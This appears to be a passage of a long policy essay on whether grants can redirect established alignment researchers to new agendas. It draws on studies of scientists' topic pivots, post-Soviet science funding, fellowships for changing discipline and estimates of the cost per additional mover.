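The gap between 7.4 and 2.2 percent comes from comparing different people, and those who make large pivots may differ from those who don't. Some may move because their old research was going badly. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person, the gap was much smaller. In a sample of authors who had published several papers in the same field and journal between 2005 and 2010, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 was associated with a drop of 7.5 percentage points in the chance of a highly cited paper. The drop was 4.1 points within one author's work, and 3.1 points within one author's papers in a single journal, where a similar audience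 would see both the familiar work and the new.

That last comparison suggests that perhaps a quarter of the remaining penalty has to do with where people can publish after they change subjects. That quarter includes some of the lost standing that makes specialists reluctant to move. The rest may reflect weaker work, or readers in the new area who don't yet know the author.

### Scientists who had a reason to leave

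A researcher who freely picks a new subject may do so because of a good idea, or because the old ideas have run out. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that gave researchers a reason to change subjects regardless of what ideas they had. They used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because it is unreliable. Scientists who had been building on the paper, but had not written it, suddenly had less reason to continue in that direction.

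The study followed 13,455 retracted papers. About 165,000 authors had cited one of them before its retraction, 18,505 of them at least twice. The controls were authors with similar publication records who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, those who had cited the paper at least twice increased their average pivot size by 0.037 compared with the control group, and their share of highly cited papers fell by 0.7 percentage points. For all who had cited it at least once, the changes were smaller, at 0.025 and 0.4 percentage points.

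These numbers are small because citing a paper twice is a weak tie, but the loss was large relative to the size of the move. If the move alone caused it, each increase of 0.1 in pivot size reduced the chance of a highly cited paper by almost two percentage points, several times the rate found when comparing an author's ordinary papers. Scientists who leave because something has gone wrong may well do worse than those who leave for an idea they like. But a retraction can also hurt scientists who stay, by wasting their work in progress or making readers suspicious of the whole subject, so the move may not have caused all of the loss.

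A smaller comparison in psychology shows that second problem more clearly. In 2015 a large project tried to repeat 100 published studies, and 64 failed to replicate. The 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited those 64 studies increased their pivot size by only 0.014, but their share of highly cited papers fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the change of subject caused the whole loss, a complete pivot would lower the chance of a highly cited paper by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so this may be due to chance, but the failed replications may also have damaged these researchers' work in other ways.

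This is probably the part of the study most relevant to alignment, because a specialist who concludes that an agenda rests on a mistake is in much the same position as someone whose main source has been withdrawn. The specialist has good reason to leave but should still expect their next few papers to do worse than their old ones.

COVID-19 drew scientists to a new topic, and in 2020 they published about 95,500 papers on it, many by people from distant subjects. Those papers had not had time to collect citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often each journal's earlier papers had become highly cited. Larger pivots were still associated with worse results, including among the COVID-19 papers and within the work of scientists who published on both COVID-19 and something else that year.

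The penalty was less consistent for COVID-19 papers, however. It appeared in about 60 percent of the fields with enough of them to test, compared with about 90 percent for other papers from 2020. Some of those fields had few COVID-19 papers, so part of the difference may be noise, but strong demand for a subject could plausibly make journals more forgiving of outsiders.

Papers on COVID-19 had an average of 1.5 more authors than was normal in their field, and unusually many of those authors had never worked together before. Many scientists apparently entered the subject by joining people with complementary skills, which is quicker than retraining alone. Collaboration did not remove the penalty, which appeared in both large and small teams, but papers by larger teams and new collaborators tended to do better overall. A transition grant that covers only one person's living costs does not help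 them set up such a collaboration.

### Why funded pivots did no better

Hill and colleagues also found that, among papers from 2020, those with larger pivots were less likely to acknowledge a grant. COVID-19 papers were less likely than others to do so at every pivot size. The penalty appeared in both funded and unfunded work.

These grants were mostly for purposes other than changing direction, so the findings don't prove that money doesn't help people do so. Funders usually support a specific project that the applicant has made credible by doing similar work before. It is unsurprising that such grants seldom lead to large pivots, or that they don't prevent the penalty when they do. A grant that pays someone to spend nine months learning a new subject before writing anything might have a different effect, but the data do not separate out such grants, and a paper published two years after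 one might not mention it.

A fair test would also have to account for what each author would have produced without the money. Some pivots might never have happened without funding. Papers from those pivots would count towards the penalty if they did worse than the author's usual work, even though the grant had achieved its purpose.

A paper can also attract many citations by advancing a popular line of research that turns out to lead nowhere, which is what a specialist who has lost faith in an agenda thinks is happening. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of research, made a related complaint about an earlier version of the study. The referee praised the data and the breadth of the method, but argued that the benefits of pivoting get too little attention and that the timing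 of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results.

Hill and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition can explain it only if it takes longer than a decade. The penalty also extends beyond academic citations. Papers with large pivots were less likely to be cited in patents, and patents further from the inventor's earlier work had a lower market value, judging by how the owner's share price reacted when the patent was issued. None of these measures would capture the value of abandoning an unpromising approach to alignment, though. The study is good evidence that changing subject sets scientists back by the usual measures of a scientific career, and that loss is a real part of *C*, but a funder cannot tell from it whether the change was worthwhile.

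### Experience makes less difference than one might expect

Funders would do better to concentrate on junior specialists if moving to a new topic set older scientists back much more, but the evidence that it does is mixed. When Hill and colleagues compared different people, the penalty for moving grew slightly with each year of experience. When they compared papers by the same person, the drop was 5 percentage points for people one to three years into their careers and about 3 points for those with ten years or more, though the estimates are uncertain enough that the two drops could be the same size.

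Other research also suggests that specializing matters more early in a career. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* (2022) follows medical researchers over time. When they became more specialized by one standard deviation, their papers received about 25 percent more citations each. The gain was smaller for experienced researchers, but specializing did no harm at any career stage in the data. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019) reports that the most productive scientists switch topics less than their peers in roughly the first 12 years of their careers, and more after that.

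Switching topics doesn't necessarily make senior scientists productive. Those with large groups can add a topic by hiring someone who knows it, and young scientists may switch because their current topic is too hard or bores them. Most alignment specialists are probably still in the first 12 years of their careers, when frequent switching tends to go with low output, and few have a group that could start on a new topic before they do. A researcher with 15 years in agent foundations and a strong reputation might survive a bad year more easily than someone who finished a doctorate in 2023, even if the younger person has less to unlearn.

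### Larger grants or longer ones

Defenders of transition grants could reply that the amounts and terms are wrong, and that specialists would take more risks with longer grants. Myers and Tham (2023) tested a similar idea in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, using a survey of professors at about 150 leading US research universities. They asked each professor to imagine suddenly receiving a grant for any research they liked, and randomly varied its size and length. The professors then chose from five ways the grant could change their work: riskier projects, faster work, projects less related to their current research, larger versions of ongoing projects, or greater accuracy.

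Longer grants made all professors less concerned with speed, but made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Larger grants made professors more likely to expand what they were already doing, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore. This casts some doubt on the idea that a sufficiently generous grant will free a specialist to change topics, since a specialist who can spend the money freely may do more of the same work.

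All of these effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the share of professors choosing a given option by one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies more than it affects what recipients do with the grant, which fits what Myers found at NIH.

They also asked what professors would trade for more time. Their model assumes that a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is worth

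*v* = *α* *A*^*γ* *D*^(1−*γ*)

to a researcher, where *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight they put on money. The estimate was about 0.8, so a 1 percent increase in size was worth about four times as much as a 1 percent increase in length (0.8/0.2). The average professor would give up only around $50,000 of a grant to have it last another year. For comparison, the median grant at these universities was $300,000 over three years.

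Professors can care little about how long a grant lasts because their salary usually continues after it ends. A year's extension gives them longer to spend the same research budget. An independent alignment researcher's income stops when the grant ends, so the $50,000 figure is a poor guide to what they would give up for another year. A stipend's amount and length are also hard to separate, since someone who lives cheaply can make the money last longer.

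The result about risk is more useful. Most of the transition grants that Putz described last less than a year, and a recipient who has resigned to take one has even less security than an untenured professor. If longer grants encourage risk only in people whose jobs are safe, a nine-month grant is unlikely to make such a recipient bolder, and another three months would hardly change that. Taken at face value, the survey's figures imply that making grants a third longer would shift perhaps two recipients in a hundred toward riskier work. That estimate is unreliable, though, because the professors were answering a hypothetical question about much larger grants.

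An employer's promise to hold a post open would provide some of the benefits of tenure, but the survey did not test that. It also did not measure what professors did with real grants. Some schemes that give established scientists long funding with few conditions have been followed by more changes of direction.

### From medical science to alignment

Alignment agendas are younger than most fields of medicine and in some cases closer together, which should make it easier to move between them. Hill and colleagues sort science into 154 fields, and most technical alignment research would fall within one or two of them. When scientists switched between 22 broader fields, their average pivot size rose from about 0.5 to 0.7 and their chance of a highly cited paper fell by about 40 percent. A physicist who enters alignment makes roughly that kind of move. A move from interpretability to AI control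 is much shorter and should reduce the chance of a highly cited paper much less.

Even in agent foundations, which is further away, a newcomer has only a few decades of closely related work to catch up on, while a medical field may have a century's worth. But a young agenda also has fewer textbooks and courses, so newcomers rely more on its few mentors.

Pivot size would be hard to apply to alignment without changes. The measure depends on journals, but alignment researchers often publish at conferences, as preprints or on online forums. In the data that Hill and colleagues used, each year's conference proceedings count as a new journal, so a computer scientist who cites this year's edition instead of last year's can appear to have changed subject. Larger pivots went with more citations in only a few fields, and three of these were small branches of computing, including distributed computing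 and computer hardware. The larger branches showed the usual penalty. Comparing the texts of a researcher's papers and posts would be a better way to measure pivots when evaluating transition grants.

Alignment researchers who change topics avoid some of the costs that medical scientists face. Theorists don't need a laboratory, and interpretability researchers can rent computing power instead of buying a $100,000 instrument, though they can't rent access to a company's unreleased models. But a medical scientist who changes subjects can usually find dozens of possible employers and several funders in the new one, while an alignment specialist may find two or three.

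The penalty also suggests a rough test of whether a move is worthwhile. If changing agenda reduces the chance of an important result, results in the new agenda have to be worth correspondingly more. At the extremes of Hill and colleagues' data, they would need to be worth about 3.4 times as much (7.4/2.2), but that figure compares different people. Within one author's work, an increase of 0.2 in pivot size reduces the chance by about 0.8 percentage points. If the chance falls from 5 percent to 4.2 percent, for example, results in the new agenda need to be worth only about 1.2 times as much. Specialists who have lost faith in their agenda must think the difference in value is far larger than that. The test assumes that important results in alignment are lost at the same rate as highly cited papers in science generally, and nobody knows whether they are. But it does suggest that lower output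 is a weak reason for a specialist with serious doubts to stay.

The loss should also shrink with time. Pivot size compares a paper with the previous three years of work, so a researcher who stays with a new agenda eventually no longer counts as pivoting. A specialist funded for only six months would face the penalty at its worst and might have to apply for the next grant with their weakest papers.

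Myers found that scientists' willingness to apply fell very quickly as funding calls moved further from their earlier work, so transition grants that fund two short moves may attract specialists who would not make one long move. An interpretability researcher could first join a project on the mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, then take up agent foundations a year or two later with better mathematics and a few colleagues who can vouch for it. Two moves might lose at least as much output in total as one, and a funder would have to pay for both.

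## What earlier schemes for established scientists achieved

State funding for science in Russia fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Established scientists suddenly had little or no pay, and foreign donors offered them money on two very different conditions. The financier George Soros provided bridge funding and asked scientists to carry on with the research they were already doing. The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992, attempted something like redirection by asking weapons scientists to do civilian research. The ISTC eventually paid many times more people than work in alignment today.

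### Soros's emergency grants

In 1993 Soros's International Science Foundation began giving researchers in the former Soviet Union $500 each, about a year's salary. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017) reports that the programme supported more than 28,000 scientists. Among those who only just qualified, the grant more than doubled publications and kept significantly more people in science. A 2011 working paper by Ganguli with the same title explains the method and gives fuller results.

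The foundation wanted to pay people within months, so it used a simple threshold. Applicants needed three papers since 1988 in international journals or in leading Soviet ones. They also had to certify that they would spend most of 1993 continuing the project named in their application, and that in 1992 they had worked abroad for no more than three months and earned no more than $1,000. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money, and nobody checked afterwards what they did with it.

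The threshold allowed a fair comparison between scientists who just qualified for a grant and those who just missed. Ganguli imagines two Moscow physicists of about the same age, each with two papers from 1992. One published a third paper in 1988 and qualifies, while the other published a third in 1987 and does not. They are probably equally able, so if recipients and non-recipients later differ across many such pairs, the difference is likely to come from the grant.

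Because many eligible scientists never applied and names were hard to match to records, being just above the threshold raised the chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Scientists just above it published roughly 0.4 more papers from 1994 to 1997 than those just below, so if the grants caused the whole difference, each grant produced about 2.7 extra papers (0.4/0.15). Ganguli's main estimate is lower, at 1.9 extra papers per grant. The average scientist just below the threshold published 1.7 papers. From 1994 to 2002 the gain was 4.8 papers per grant, at a cost of about $100 per paper.

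The grants also made recipients 40 percentage points more likely to stay in science between 1998 and 2002. Half of the scientists just below the threshold stayed. Ganguli counted people as staying if they published at least one paper in those years, which would miss someone who had moved into teaching.

These large effects come from dividing small differences by 0.15, so they are less certain than they look. A simpler calculation compares everyone just above the threshold with everyone just below, whether or not they took a grant. By this measure, eligible scientists published about 20 percent more each year. This understates what a grant did for recipients, but it confirms that the programme had an effect.

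The effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow. Scientists in the capital had better-paid jobs available and more chance of finding another funder, so $500 made less difference to their choice. Most alignment researchers in 2026 are more like the Moscow scientists, since several funders are expanding and many specialists could earn more in industry. But a theorist who has just lost a post in a small research agenda is more like those outside Moscow, and a modest stipend might determine whether that person stays in research.

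Ganguli did not measure whether recipients changed topics, which the foundation had asked them not to do. The study is good evidence that bridge funding can keep established researchers working for years, which at least leaves them able to change direction later.

### Delayed grants in American laboratories

A gap in funding can do damage even when the grant is later renewed. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) studied delays in renewing the National Institutes of Health's R01 grants, which typically support an independent laboratory for four or five years. All of the grants in the study were eventually renewed, but some were more than 30 days late. Tham compared spending at laboratories whose renewals were late with spending at those whose renewals came on time.

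Laboratories that depended on a single R01 grant spent an average of 26 percent less per month over a two-year period around the grant's expiry, and 94 percent less at the lowest point. They began cutting before the old grant ran out and caught up about nine months after it expired. Laboratories with more than one such grant kept their total spending steady.

Most of the reduction was in payments to employees. Some of them may have kept working on other money, such as a graduate student who took a teaching post, but Tham could not see what universities spent from their own funds. The delays were also not random, since the agency may first renew the projects it considers best. Tham's estimates of the effect on publications were too imprecise to show whether there was one.

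For a researcher living on grants, the timing of these cuts matters as much as their size. Like Abram Demski at MIRI, the laboratories lost working time before their money ran out, so a funder that waits until a specialist is out of work will be too late to prevent some of the harm. Laboratories with a second grant were well protected, which suggests that a specialist with two funders could take the risk of losing one by changing agenda.

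Tham did not study changes of topic, but mentions the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's scheme, which seems to encourage them. It supports biomedical researchers for longer than an R01 grant does and gives them more freedom over what they study. Azoulay, Graff-Zivin and Manso found in 2011 that the institute's researchers were more likely than others to explore new directions and to write high-impact papers. This fits the idea that security makes people bolder. But the institute picks scientists it expects to be unusually original, and its programme is too expensive to copy widely.

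### Civilian research for weapons scientists

The ISTC's founders worried that Soviet experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would sell their knowledge abroad if they could not support their families at home. The centre opened in Moscow in 1994, and a similar one in Ukraine began funding projects a year later. Scientists proposed civilian projects through their research institutes and governments, and the donor countries chose which to fund. The centres then paid the scientists directly into personal bank accounts.

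GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that senior weapons scientists received $20 to $22 a day tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. Their projects included anticancer drugs, reactor safety and pollution cleanup. American officials tried to screen out disguised weapons research. For example, they rejected a plan for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because the same technology could launch several warheads.

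Between 1994 and 2000 the United States funded 590 projects at the two centres, and these projects employed about 9,700 senior weapons scientists. The exact share this represents is unknown, because estimates of the number of such scientists in the Soviet Union range from 30,000 to 75,000. The ISTC kept growing, and moved from Moscow to Kazakhstan in 2015. By the end of 2017 it had paid $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists, an average of about $7,500 each, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*.

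These totals include people who did very little civilian work. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or fewer on them, and some only a few. The rules allowed them to use the rest of the year for their institutes' own research, which in Russia could include nuclear weapons. GAO found that the centres monitored their projects properly, but they had no right to check what scientists did outside those projects or after the projects ended.

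The ISTC had never promised a complete change of career. For the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996), a committee of American experts visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that the centre had met its main goal of offering worthwhile civilian work, although grants covered on average only about half of each researcher's time. The committee considered even part-time support desirable because it encouraged openness and international contacts. It also noted that the founders had recognised from the start that a year or two of support would not be enough for a permanent move.

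Much of the civilian research was also fairly close to what the scientists already knew. At the Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute, engineers who had helped develop a Soviet supersonic airliner worked on reducing the drag and noise of civil aircraft. They kept their posts, colleagues and equipment, and could use their existing skills. This removed most of the difficulty of switching, but it also meant a smaller change than an interpretability researcher would face in learning agent foundations.

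A lasting move requires someone to pay for the new work after the grant ends, and few in Russia could. The National Research Council found that private industry was too weak to create much demand for new technology, and that most weapons scientists had no experience of finding customers. One researcher had founded a company that made laser measuring instruments and had more orders than it could accept, but the council thought this was exceptional. Alignment specialists face a similar difficulty, on a much smaller scale, if they retrain for a research agenda with only two or three employers.

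The ISTC shows that thousands of established specialists will take up a new topic part-time if someone pays them well and lets them stay where they are, but there is no good evidence of how many gave up their old one.

### What Russian scientists told a survey

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of Western money relied on what scientists said about their plans. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) used a survey of more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

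According to the Wilson Center, 21 percent of respondents said they would consider working in a country such as Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The figure was 12 percent among those who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among the rest, and Ball concluded that the programmes worked. These figures don't quite fit together, because two equal groups with those rates would average about 18.5 percent, but the difference between the groups is much larger than that discrepancy.

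Scientists who won grants may have differed from the others beforehand. Many probably had better foreign contacts, and some of those who never applied may have disliked working with the West. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison, since they had also wanted a grant, but the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied. A sample of 600 would also contain only about 72 rejected applicants, too few for a precise estimate.

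Telling an interviewer that you would consider a job abroad is also much easier than taking one. Some respondents may have exaggerated out of frustration with their pay, and others may have concealed plans that would have got them into trouble. Recipients who hoped for more Western money had a further reason to give a reassuring answer.

The survey's sample missed some of the people who mattered most because Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes. The US State Department's ISTC programme funded the survey to evaluate its own support for Russian science. Both facts are reasons to treat the results with caution.

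The survey is limited evidence about redirection, mainly because Ball and Gerber asked scientists where they might work. A physicist who would never move to North Korea could still have continued the same weapons research in Russia. Their closest question about research topics was whether Western grants had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses, and 61 percent of respondents agreed. But respondents were giving an opinion about Russian scientists in general, and Ball and Gerber did not compare anyone's projects before and after a grant.

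### How a programme for specialists came to pay newcomers

The US Department of Energy ran a sister scheme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which also aimed to create permanent private-sector jobs for weapons scientists. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Robinson, 2008) reported the results of an audit to Congress. In 97 projects with complete payment records, 3,472 of the 6,453 people paid, or 54 percent, claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. The department's guidance said that at least 60 percent of each project's participants should have such experience, but 58 of the projects fell short.

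At least 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were no older than 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. Auditors interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at 10 said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The programme had therefore begun to help weapons institutes replace the experts it was meant to move into other work.

The figure of 54 percent may be too high, because participants had reason not to declare a background in secret weapons research. Three officials at American laboratories told the auditors that Russian law prohibited asking about it. The dates of birth are harder to dispute. Project staff also changed greatly between proposal and payment. One project listed 27 people when it applied but paid 152, and the auditors found no updated list in its files.

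The department said it had helped create 2,790 long-term jobs, but that figure included many part-time posts and came from company and institute reports that the department did not check. The auditors could not confirm that many of the jobs existed.

Alignment funders want newcomers, so the same drift would do them much less harm. But the case shows how easily a scheme for specialists can end up mainly supporting other people if the funder counts everyone it pays as a success. Auditors could check who was supported from the Department of Energy's payment records, but the public totals for alignment's transition grants do not let outsiders do the same.

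### Fellowships for changing discipline

Weapons scientists took up new work because their old pay had collapsed, whereas the Mellon Foundation's New Directions Fellowships let professors learn another discipline while their careers are going well. The fellowships are for scholars in the humanities and related social sciences, such as a historian who needs formal training in economics. The latest guidelines limited eligibility to faculty members who had finished a doctorate 6 to 12 years earlier and allowed each university only one nominee (Mellon Foundation, 2025).

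The Mellon Foundation requires the training to open up a new area of inquiry, and learning a language or a technique such as computer mapping is not enough by itself. Applicants don't have to be complete beginners. Mellon explains in its *New Directions Fellowships FAQs* (2025) that many have had some exposure to the new subject, which helps them find good questions.

Fellows receive one academic year's salary, two-ninths of that salary for each of two summers, and the cost of their courses. Someone who earns $90,000 for the academic year would get $130,000 plus course fees. The maximum is $300,000 over two to three years. CU Boulder's *Andrew W. Mellon New Directions Fellowship* lists typical budgets of $175,000 to $250,000, which is roughly three to four times BlueDot's average transition grant.

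The fellow evidently keeps their faculty post. Boston University's *Mellon Foundation New Directions Fellowship 2025* (2025) says the university is expected to spend whatever the award saves it on academic purposes, preferably in the fellow's own department, which would make no sense if the fellow had left the faculty.

Schmidt Science Fellows supports larger changes of subject by much younger people. It pays $110,000 a year for one to two years of research outside the field of the fellow's doctorate. According to Boston University, nominees in the current competition must receive their doctorate between May 2026 and June 2027. They have studied one subject for years but have not yet built a career in it, so they resemble a newly qualified physicist entering alignment more than an established specialist.

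Schmidt Science Fellows' *2025 guidance for nominating partners* rules out moves into a closely related sub-discipline, even if the fellow would apply it to a very different problem. An interpretability student who wanted to take up AI control would probably fail this test, while one who wanted to study mathematical logic might pass. The programme also helps fellows find a host laboratory (MIT, *Schmidt Science Fellowship*), whereas a cash grant leaves that to the recipient.

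| Scheme | Who it is for | Length | Money | Old post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellon New Directions | Humanities faculty 6 to 12 years after a doctorate | 2 to 3 years | A year's salary, two summers and course fees, up to $300,000 | Kept |
| Schmidt Science Fellows | New doctorates in science, engineering, mathematics or computing | 1 to 2 years | $110,000 a year | None to keep |
| BlueDot transition grants | People moving into AI safety or biosecurity | Varies | $20,000 to $200,000 in total | Resign or arrange leave |
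| MATS Residency | Experienced people, including some changing focus within AI safety | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year | Depends on the employer |

Mellon's terms suit a cautious specialist best, because a professor whose new subject goes badly still has a job, a salary and a reputation in the old one. This protection lasts for the whole fellowship, compared with three months for the alignment specialist on unpaid leave in the earlier example.

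These terms would be hard to copy for an alignment specialist at a company. A university gains when a historian comes back knowing economics, because the historian goes on teaching there and can write books that nobody else in the department could. An AI company that holds a post open for an interpretability researcher has less to gain if that person hopes to leave for agent foundations. It might agree more readily if the researcher planned to bring the new methods back to the old team, so guaranteeing a post favours people who want to add a second subject over those who want to switch.

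Neither Mellon nor Schmidt appears to have published a comparison of its fellows' later research with that of unsuccessful nominees. Both choose people a university has already identified as exceptional, so a list of successful fellows would not show what the money achieved. Their fellowship terms are useful examples of how to support a change of subject, but there is little evidence about how many established scholars the programs have led to change fields permanently.

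### Paying for topics instead

A funder can also pay for research on the topics it wants without trying to change researchers' careers. The UK AI Security Institute does this through the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The institute announced 60 first-round awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, along with an increase in total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The average award would have been £450,000 if the first round had used all of the money, but it was presumably lower because the institute also planned a second round for the summer of 2026.

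Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute worked with shortlisted applicants to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the applications in full. Successful projects cover fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

The institute describes three of them in detail, and two bring in prominent researchers from other disciplines. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They plan to use the same tools to work out how to control AI systems, including what the systems should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who both trained as physicists, will test a method of training neural networks that Silverstein had already helped develop and that should give more predictable results.

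The third project belongs to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is trying to build an AI system that judges claims reliably without pursuing goals of its own. It was already working on AI safety, so this award looks more like support for existing work than for a move into the field.

None of the three is a clear case of redirection. The economists and physicists are new to alignment, though they are among the most established people any alignment funder has supported. The institute has not published what all 60 teams worked on before, and the list of fields describes the projects rather than the people. A project on learning theory could come from a mathematician new to alignment, a theorist who has worked on it for years, or an interpretability researcher who has changed agenda.

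Funding work on a particular topic, rather than a career change, avoids much of the disruption of switching fields. Bergemann and Morris can keep their professorships, students and standing among economists, and can start from methods they know better than almost anyone. If the project fails, they can return to their other research immediately. The ISTC did the same when it paid aircraft engineers to work on civil aircraft. In both cases the funder found a new problem that suited the researchers' existing skills, which is quicker than retraining them and probably produces better work at first.

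This approach is less useful to specialists who think their methods are the problem. An interpretability researcher who now believes only mathematical theory will help can't apply interpretability to a new question. That person needs time to study before proposing anything. But the institute judges applications partly on feasibility and the team's ability, which favours people who can already do the work.

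Researchers could avoid this by applying as a team. An interpretability researcher could join a mathematician's project, contribute experiments at first and learn the theory from colleagues, much as many scientists entered COVID-19 research by joining people with complementary skills. The award would pay for the project, and the specialist would change agenda gradually while contributing to it. A personal transition grant would still be better for someone who doesn't yet know which agenda to join.

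## Would recipients have moved without the grant?

Ganguli could estimate what Soros's grants achieved because the records also covered scientists who had narrowly missed getting one. Alignment funders can usually find out what their recipients did next, but not what the same people would have done without the money, and they need both to estimate additionality.

A funder has to ask whether a grant recipient would have moved anyway, and whether someone as good would otherwise have filled the role. Suppose an engineer lives on a transition grant for six months and then takes a job testing AI models at a nonprofit. An engineer who had savings and had already decided to leave would probably have made the move without the grant. Even if the grant made the move possible, the nonprofit may have had another applicant who would have done the job just as well, in which case the grant greatly changed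 the engineer's career but hardly increased the amount of safety research.

Given the competition for research posts, a newcomer could well take one that someone else would have filled. This is less likely in an agenda with three researchers and no queue of people able to join them. An independent researcher doesn't fill a vacancy, though the grant may use up money that another researcher would have received.

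A specialist who switches research agendas also leaves a job. Unless the old employer can easily replace them, a funder should count only the difference in value between the two agendas as the grant's benefit.

### An earlier start or a different career

Many grants probably bring a move forward instead of causing it. Bryce Cai, a past recipient whom Coefficient Giving profiles, estimates that his transition would have come several months later without the grant. On that estimate, the grant added several months of work.

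The details of Cai's case make even this less certain. He had planned to spend the grant period on introductory projects in interpretability and AI control, but dropped that plan when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship that led to his present job. Internship offers don't usually stay open for several months, so he might have ended up somewhere else if he had started later. Cecil Abungu, another recipient, says that without his second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate, so for him the grant mostly protected his time.

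A grant can be an expensive way to get someone to start earlier if they would have moved anyway. If a grant of $63,000, BlueDot's average, brings a move forward by four months, each extra year of work costs $189,000. That is within the range the MATS Residency pays experienced people to do research. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within a few years may still think the grant is worth the money, because four months is a larger share of the time left.

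When choosing applicants, BlueDot gives more weight to an earlier start than Coefficient Giving does. BlueDot accepts a change in the timing, focus, ambition, quality or likelihood of a move, so Cai's starting several months earlier would clearly qualify. It would also qualify with Coefficient Giving if he couldn't find the money elsewhere, because Coefficient Giving considers whether applicants have other sources of support, not whether they would eventually have moved.

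Both tests rely heavily on applicants' own accounts. Coefficient Giving's rule gives applicants some reason not to look very hard for other funding, and applicants to BlueDot can nearly always describe a more ambitious version of their plan. BlueDot's preference for people who are already moving into the field helps it avoid those who will never follow through, but someone who has spent their evenings on alignment research for a year is also more likely than most to make the move without a grant.

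### The cost of each additional mover

If a grant costs *G* and a share *p* of recipients move only because of it, the funder pays

*G* / *p*

for each additional mover. No funder has measured *p*, so the shares in this table are assumptions, applied to BlueDot's average grant of $63,000. The last two columns also assume that each additional mover works in the field for five years. The final one adds the benefit of earlier starts, on the assumption that everyone else would have made the same move six months later.

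| Assumed share who moved because of the grant | Cost per additional mover | Cost per extra year of work, additional movers only | Cost per extra year of work, with earlier starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $630,000 | $126,000 | about $66,000 |
| 30% | $210,000 | $42,000 | about $34,000 |
| 50% | $126,000 | $25,200 | about $23,000 |

If 10 percent of recipients moved only because of the grant, BlueDot's 84 grants would have produced about eight additional movers. At 50 percent, they would have produced 42. Earlier starts nearly halve the cost of an extra year of work at 10 percent but make little difference at 50 percent. A funder that thinks most of its recipients would have moved anyway can therefore still defend its grants, but it has to show that the grants led recipients to start sooner.

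The cost rises further if someone equally good would have filled the role anyway. If that is true in half of cases, the funder pays twice as much for each real addition to the field, or $420,000 at an assumed share of 30 percent.

For specialists, *p* is the share who change agenda because of the grant, and the grant size *G* is likely to be larger. If *G* is BlueDot's maximum of $200,000 and *p* is 30 percent, each additional redirection would cost about $667,000. The formula ignores the value of some recipients examining another agenda closely and finding good reasons not to join it.

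### What training programmes publish about their effects

An evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 of the field's talent programmes in 2026, including MATS, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. The specialist used AI to search for published results, then checked each figure against the programme's own pages. Nobody has done such an audit of personal grants.

None of the 17 programmes had published results for a comparison group, whether of rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people assigned at random. Those that mentioned what would have happened without the programme had only asked participants. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. The auditor thought this a poor return on at least $70 million of spending, but accepted that these are small, busy organisations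 with few staff trained in evaluation.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of those who replied, 78 percent were working on alignment, either in a job or internship or independently. The share among all alumni would be about 36 percent if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and about 90 percent if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but alumni who had left the field were presumably less interested in answering, so the true share is probably below 78 percent.

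In the survey, 78 percent of respondents also said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and a person can say "possibly" about almost anything. Ten percent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months.

Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. The auditor considered this perhaps the most important result in the survey, because people keen enough to work unpaid are the most likely to have entered alignment on their own. MATS's measured results may therefore partly reflect how well it selects people.

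That is a reasonable suspicion, but people willing to attend MATS unpaid may still have needed the programme. Alumni rated their mentors and peers as its most valuable parts, and an unpaid participant would still have had both. The figure casts more doubt on the need for transition grants, which consist mostly of money. But MATS's main programme lasted only about ten weeks, and many people who could go without pay for that long could not manage the six months or a year that a transition grant often covers.

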